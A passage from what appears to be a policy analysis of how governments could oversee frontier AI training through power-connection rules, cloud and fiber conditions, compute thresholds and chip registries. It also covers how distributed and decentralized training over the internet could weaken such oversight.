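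Pipeline parallelism would prevent a member from leaving with the whole model, because each country would hold only some of the layers. No member could use or train the model alone, but any of them could halt the run by withdrawing. Training would also be slower. Governments could accept these drawbacks if they fear that a partner might leave with the model. If they mainly fear that a partner might stop the project, they would do better to give every member a full copy.

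## Rules that follow the owner, the grid or the chips instead of the site

A government that can't stop a lab by refusing it a site can regulate something the lab can't spread across sites as easily. It could count all of one owner's power connections together, decide on every large connection at the national level, put conditions on fiber and cloud companies, or regulate chips and training runs directly.

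### Adding up one owner's connections

Most large-load thresholds apply to one site at a time. According to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), FERC's suggested 50-megawatt threshold applies to a customer's total draw at a single site, even through several points of connection. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one campus into small connections, but power drawn at its other sites isn't added to the total.

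The utility Indiana Michigan Power applies special terms to new or expanded facilities of at least 70 megawatts, and to companies whose facilities together reach 150 megawatts, as Utility Dive reports. These customers have to sign a contract for at least 12 years, which can start after a five-year ramp-up period. The state's regulator approved the terms in February 2025. American Electric Power (2025), the utility's parent company, lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the parties to the settlement behind them.

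Under this rule, a company with three 60-megawatt sites has a total of 180 megawatts and falls under the special terms, although no single site reaches 70 megawatts. But each utility counts only the sites it serves, so a lab could keep a 10-gigawatt run below the company-wide threshold by spreading it over at least 67 utilities with the same rule. If a national regulator counted each company's sites across all utilities, every frontier lab would be far above the threshold. OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly 13 times the threshold.

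Labs use most of their computing for experiments, rollouts and serving users, so a limit on their total electricity use would slow them more than the loss of any one site. Indiana's rule counts this total but doesn't limit it. The rule is meant to make large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need, and a company that accepts the contract can keep growing. To gain leverage, a government would have to add a cap or require approval above a certain total.

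The government would also have to decide whose connections to count. Anthropic's sites in Indiana and Memphis belong to Amazon and SpaceXAI, which are the utilities' customers. If the government counted by the name on the utility contract, it would combine Anthropic's load in Indiana with that of Amazon's other cloud customers and miss Anthropic's use of Memphis. To count a lab's own load, the government would need data center owners to report their large tenants.

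Ordinary companies could also cross a company-wide threshold. A retailer with 500 stores drawing 300 kilowatts each would reach 150 megawatts without straining the grid anywhere. Indiana Michigan Power largely avoids this problem because the rule is part of its tariff for industrial customers. A national rule could leave out sites below a few megawatts, which would spare most retailers and still count nearly everything a frontier lab uses.

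### One national decision on every large connection

If one national authority had to approve every large connection, a lab would gain nothing by spreading its sites over several US states. The United States has no such requirement. In June 2026, FERC issued separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of a single national rule. The proposal for a national rule had drawn more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Sorg and Paullin (2026) write in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

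FERC could still go further. One of its commissioners, David LaCerte, said it would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The law firm McGuireWoods notes that FERC kept the national proceeding open and could extend its rules to regions without a regional operator. Georgia and South Carolina, which have a fifth of the power in Epoch AI's scenario, are in such regions. Most of the Texas grid, however, is outside FERC's jurisdiction.

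All of this is meant to connect data centers faster. FERC described its goal as "speed-to-power" for large users, with protection for other customers. Turning AI labs away would probably take a new law. A rule that connected a steel mill but refused an AI lab of the same size would also look discriminatory, and FERC objected to PJM's plan partly on that ground. The states would object too. Larry Gasteiger, a former FERC official who now heads a transmission industry group, said in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* that the agency had tried "very hard" to respect the states' jurisdiction.

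National approval would also burden other large users. FERC's suggested definition covers any commercial or industrial customer above the threshold, so a new factory could wait in the same queue as a data center. The Texas audit delayed every data center in the queue, whether or not it trained AI models, and a national backlog would affect many more projects.

The approval requirement would do little about sites that already have power. Foley & Lardner writes that FERC's orders protect existing deals, and a new law would probably do the same. At 30 percent of its top speed, Colossus 2 alone could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in

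100 days × (10²⁶ ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁷) ≈ 2.6 days

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less computing than that. A national authority could therefore slow the growth of labs over several years, but it couldn't stop them from training models of today's size.

### Conditions on fiber and cloud companies

A government could also apply conditions to the network links between sites. Hardly anyone besides an AI lab needs links as fast as those in Epoch AI's design for synchronous training. It could require a license for such a link, or let a lab build the route only if the lab reports what it trains.

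Limiting data speeds between sites would work only against synchronous training. Low-communication training works over far slower links, at speeds that cloud companies, video services and banks use for ordinary business. A limit low enough to prevent it would also disrupt those businesses, while a higher limit would only lead the lab to switch to low-communication training, possibly with a small loss of quality.

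Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that five included restrictions on the bandwidth or delay of data links. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers bandwidth caps one of the least effective options and says that holding household connections far below today's speeds would be politically unacceptable.

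Cloud companies are a more promising target because they know their customers. Transformer reports that they already collect data on how much computing each client uses and how much data it moves. If they shared this information, the government could add up what one customer rents from several cloud companies, wherever the sites are. A national government may also have authority over the foreign data centers of a cloud company based in its territory.

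Such checks don't have to affect most users. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes tens of thousands of H100s, so a rule could apply only to customers who rent thousands of chips at a time and exempt a small business renting a few dozen.

Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include customer checks by computing providers. In July 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warned that work on these checks and on monitoring customers' workloads was moving too slowly. The checks also don't cover companies such as Google or Meta that train models in their own data centers, so a government would need to require those companies to report directly.

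### Counting operations or chips

Several laws already impose such a duty, based on the number of operations used to train a model. Splitting the training across sites doesn't change that number. The table takes its thresholds from Rahman's list and adds the power that a 100-day run of each size would need on H100s.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Power for the run (MW) | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
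|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | 58 | Reporting to the government | Ended in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 58 | Transparency and incident reports | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 6 | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing | In force |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁴ | 0.6 | A ban on larger training runs | Proposal |

The laws in force give governments information and let them impose safety duties, but they don't replace the power to refuse a site, because a developer that meets the requirements can go ahead with its training run. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would require an authority's approval before training starts.

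The right threshold is also hard to set. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models unless the rule covered every model from a developer that had crossed it once. A lower threshold would cover them, but also bring in smaller companies and eventually universities. Any fixed threshold would miss more models as algorithms improve.

Rules about chips avoid some of these difficulties because so few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A government or alliance with authority over these companies could register each new AI chip at the factory, track it to its owner and, in an emergency, stop production.

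Owners are also easier to identify than sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them, but had identified the data centers holding only 15 percent. The gap exists partly because Epoch AI looked only for very large facilities, but a regulator starting today would still have a much more complete list of owners than of sites.

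Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. Three also include offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid license that its owner must renew regularly. A government that refused renewals could stop a run at every site at once, which no siting authority can do to a run spread over several countries. But chips already in use may lack the necessary security features, so licenses could take years to cover most of a lab's computing.

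The burden on ordinary users would be fairly small if the rules covered only specialized AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. Cloud companies, universities and other owners of AI chips would have to register them and report sales. The larger drawbacks could be political, since some proposals involve inspectors and cameras in private data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* examines only whether the measures are technically feasible.

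Chip controls also move leverage from the places that host data centers to the countries that control the supply of chips. A US state can refuse a power connection, but it can't tell TSMC where to ship its products. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have a great deal of leverage if they acted together, and if they ran a joint project, they could give it chips first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that export controls will remain useful because spreading chips over more sites doesn't reduce the number a lab needs.

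Siting and electricity would still matter for enforcement. The last resort in Koopmanschap and Barten's system is to cut power to a monitored data center. The local utility or a court might have to help, but the decision would depend on what the chips were doing, not on whether a town had wanted the building.

### Whether distributed training defeats oversight

All of these rules depend on a government being able to find out who is training large models. Researchers disagree about how long governments will be able to do that.

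Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, told Transformer that the fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites, and a government can monitor their chip purchases. These data centers cost millions or billions of dollars each, and the fiber routes between them are large construction projects.

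Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That range includes sites of the size that labs now use. Every site in Epoch AI's scenario is far above 10 megawatts, and so is a single site for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

Satellites may fail to find data centers that use less than 10 megawatts, because small data centers look much like other buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to break down as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Tracking chips and supervising known sites should keep working for longer. If a government tracked all new chips from the factory, it would need to search only for those made before the tracking began.

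Rahman is more worried, concluding that a determined developer could train above every existing threshold on sites too small to require registration, and that governments would need chip registries, whistleblower programs and inspections together to restore oversight. His estimates for the largest runs are uncertain because he extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with thousands. His remedy, like Koopmanschap and Barten's, relies more on tracking chips than on watching networks.

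The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller takes the most skeptical position. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing in general. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

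Mueller's argument is stronger in the long run than it is for today's leading labs. Frontier training still needs specialized chips in quantities that only a few companies buy, and chip registries wouldn't have to cover ordinary computers. The argument would become much stronger if people could train leading models on consumer hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise says that several of its own proposals, which monitor AI chips, would stop being useful if thousands of consumer devices could do the same work as those chips.

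Reinforcement learning could also make training easier to spread across sites, because the sites that generate rollouts need neither great size nor dedicated fiber. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that "we don't know about this new paradigm". Labs have since moved further toward reinforcement learning, but the chips that update the model still work best close together, and the rollout sites still need AI chips that a registry could track.

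This debate matters less than it may seem for a government's leverage over a known lab. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have investors, customers and thousands of employees, so they can't easily hide a large part of their business. A lab that spreads a training run over 23 legal sites can tell the government where each one is, but the government may have no authority over most of them.

### Training over the public internet

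Oversight would be harder if a model had no single developer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses "distributed" for a run that one organization coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised" for a run in which many independent parties contribute chips without a central coordinator. In a fully decentralized run, a regulator would have no company to license, and no one could switch off the whole run. No project had become fully decentralized by July 2025.

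Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the best survey of the field, concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible. The main technical obstacle is the speed of home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, ordinary synchronous training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, but low-communication methods and compression make the problem manageable.

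It would be less efficient. Epoch AI cites a result that going from one participant to eight costs as much quality as dividing the computing by 1.5. If the same loss applies each time the number of participants grows eightfold, a run with 10,000 participants would need

1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

times as much computing as a run at one site. No one has tested the pattern at anything near that scale.

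The harder task is to gather enough chips. The largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into Grok 4. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs grew about fivefold. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year:

1,000 ÷ 4⁵ ≈ 1

That gives five years, and Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half. Either way, runs over the internet would catch up around 2031 if both trends held.

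Epoch AI doubts that the chips will be available so soon. It looked at two large networks that volunteers or independent owners had built for other purposes. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what training GPT-4 needed. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data center of about one gigawatt. These comparisons suggest that decentralized training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Only the upper end of that range reaches frontier amounts of computing, and Epoch AI considers it unlikely that such networks will get there this decade.

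The runs of 2026 support that forecast. The largest, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, this took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI had estimated that the largest earlier runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so Covenant-72B raised the record little, if at all. Twenty-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is twice what Covenant-72B used.

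The model's quality is more impressive. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (84.3 percent to 80.6). But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that roughly matches it is still far behind the leading models of 2026.

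Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data center chips could join the Covenant run, and a chip registry would cover those chips. The participants exchanged their updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose which updates to use. A government could have interfered with the run through Cloudflare or the validator, although the participants might have replaced both.

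Pluralis-8B came closer to training without data centers. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics chips, trained this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The system divided the model among the machines, so none had to hold all of it. Its training loss stayed close to that of a comparison run at one site, even though machines failed during the run. A registry limited to AI chips would miss most of this hardware, but the run took only about 2.6 × 10²² operations, an eighteenth of Covenant's total. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be almost 4,000 times as large.

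The leading labs have little reason to train this way, since they can afford more efficient data centers. Epoch AI expects smaller groups to keep doing it and to publish models less capable than the frontier. As chips and algorithms improve, these groups' models will become more capable, and rules that depend on large data centers won't apply to them.
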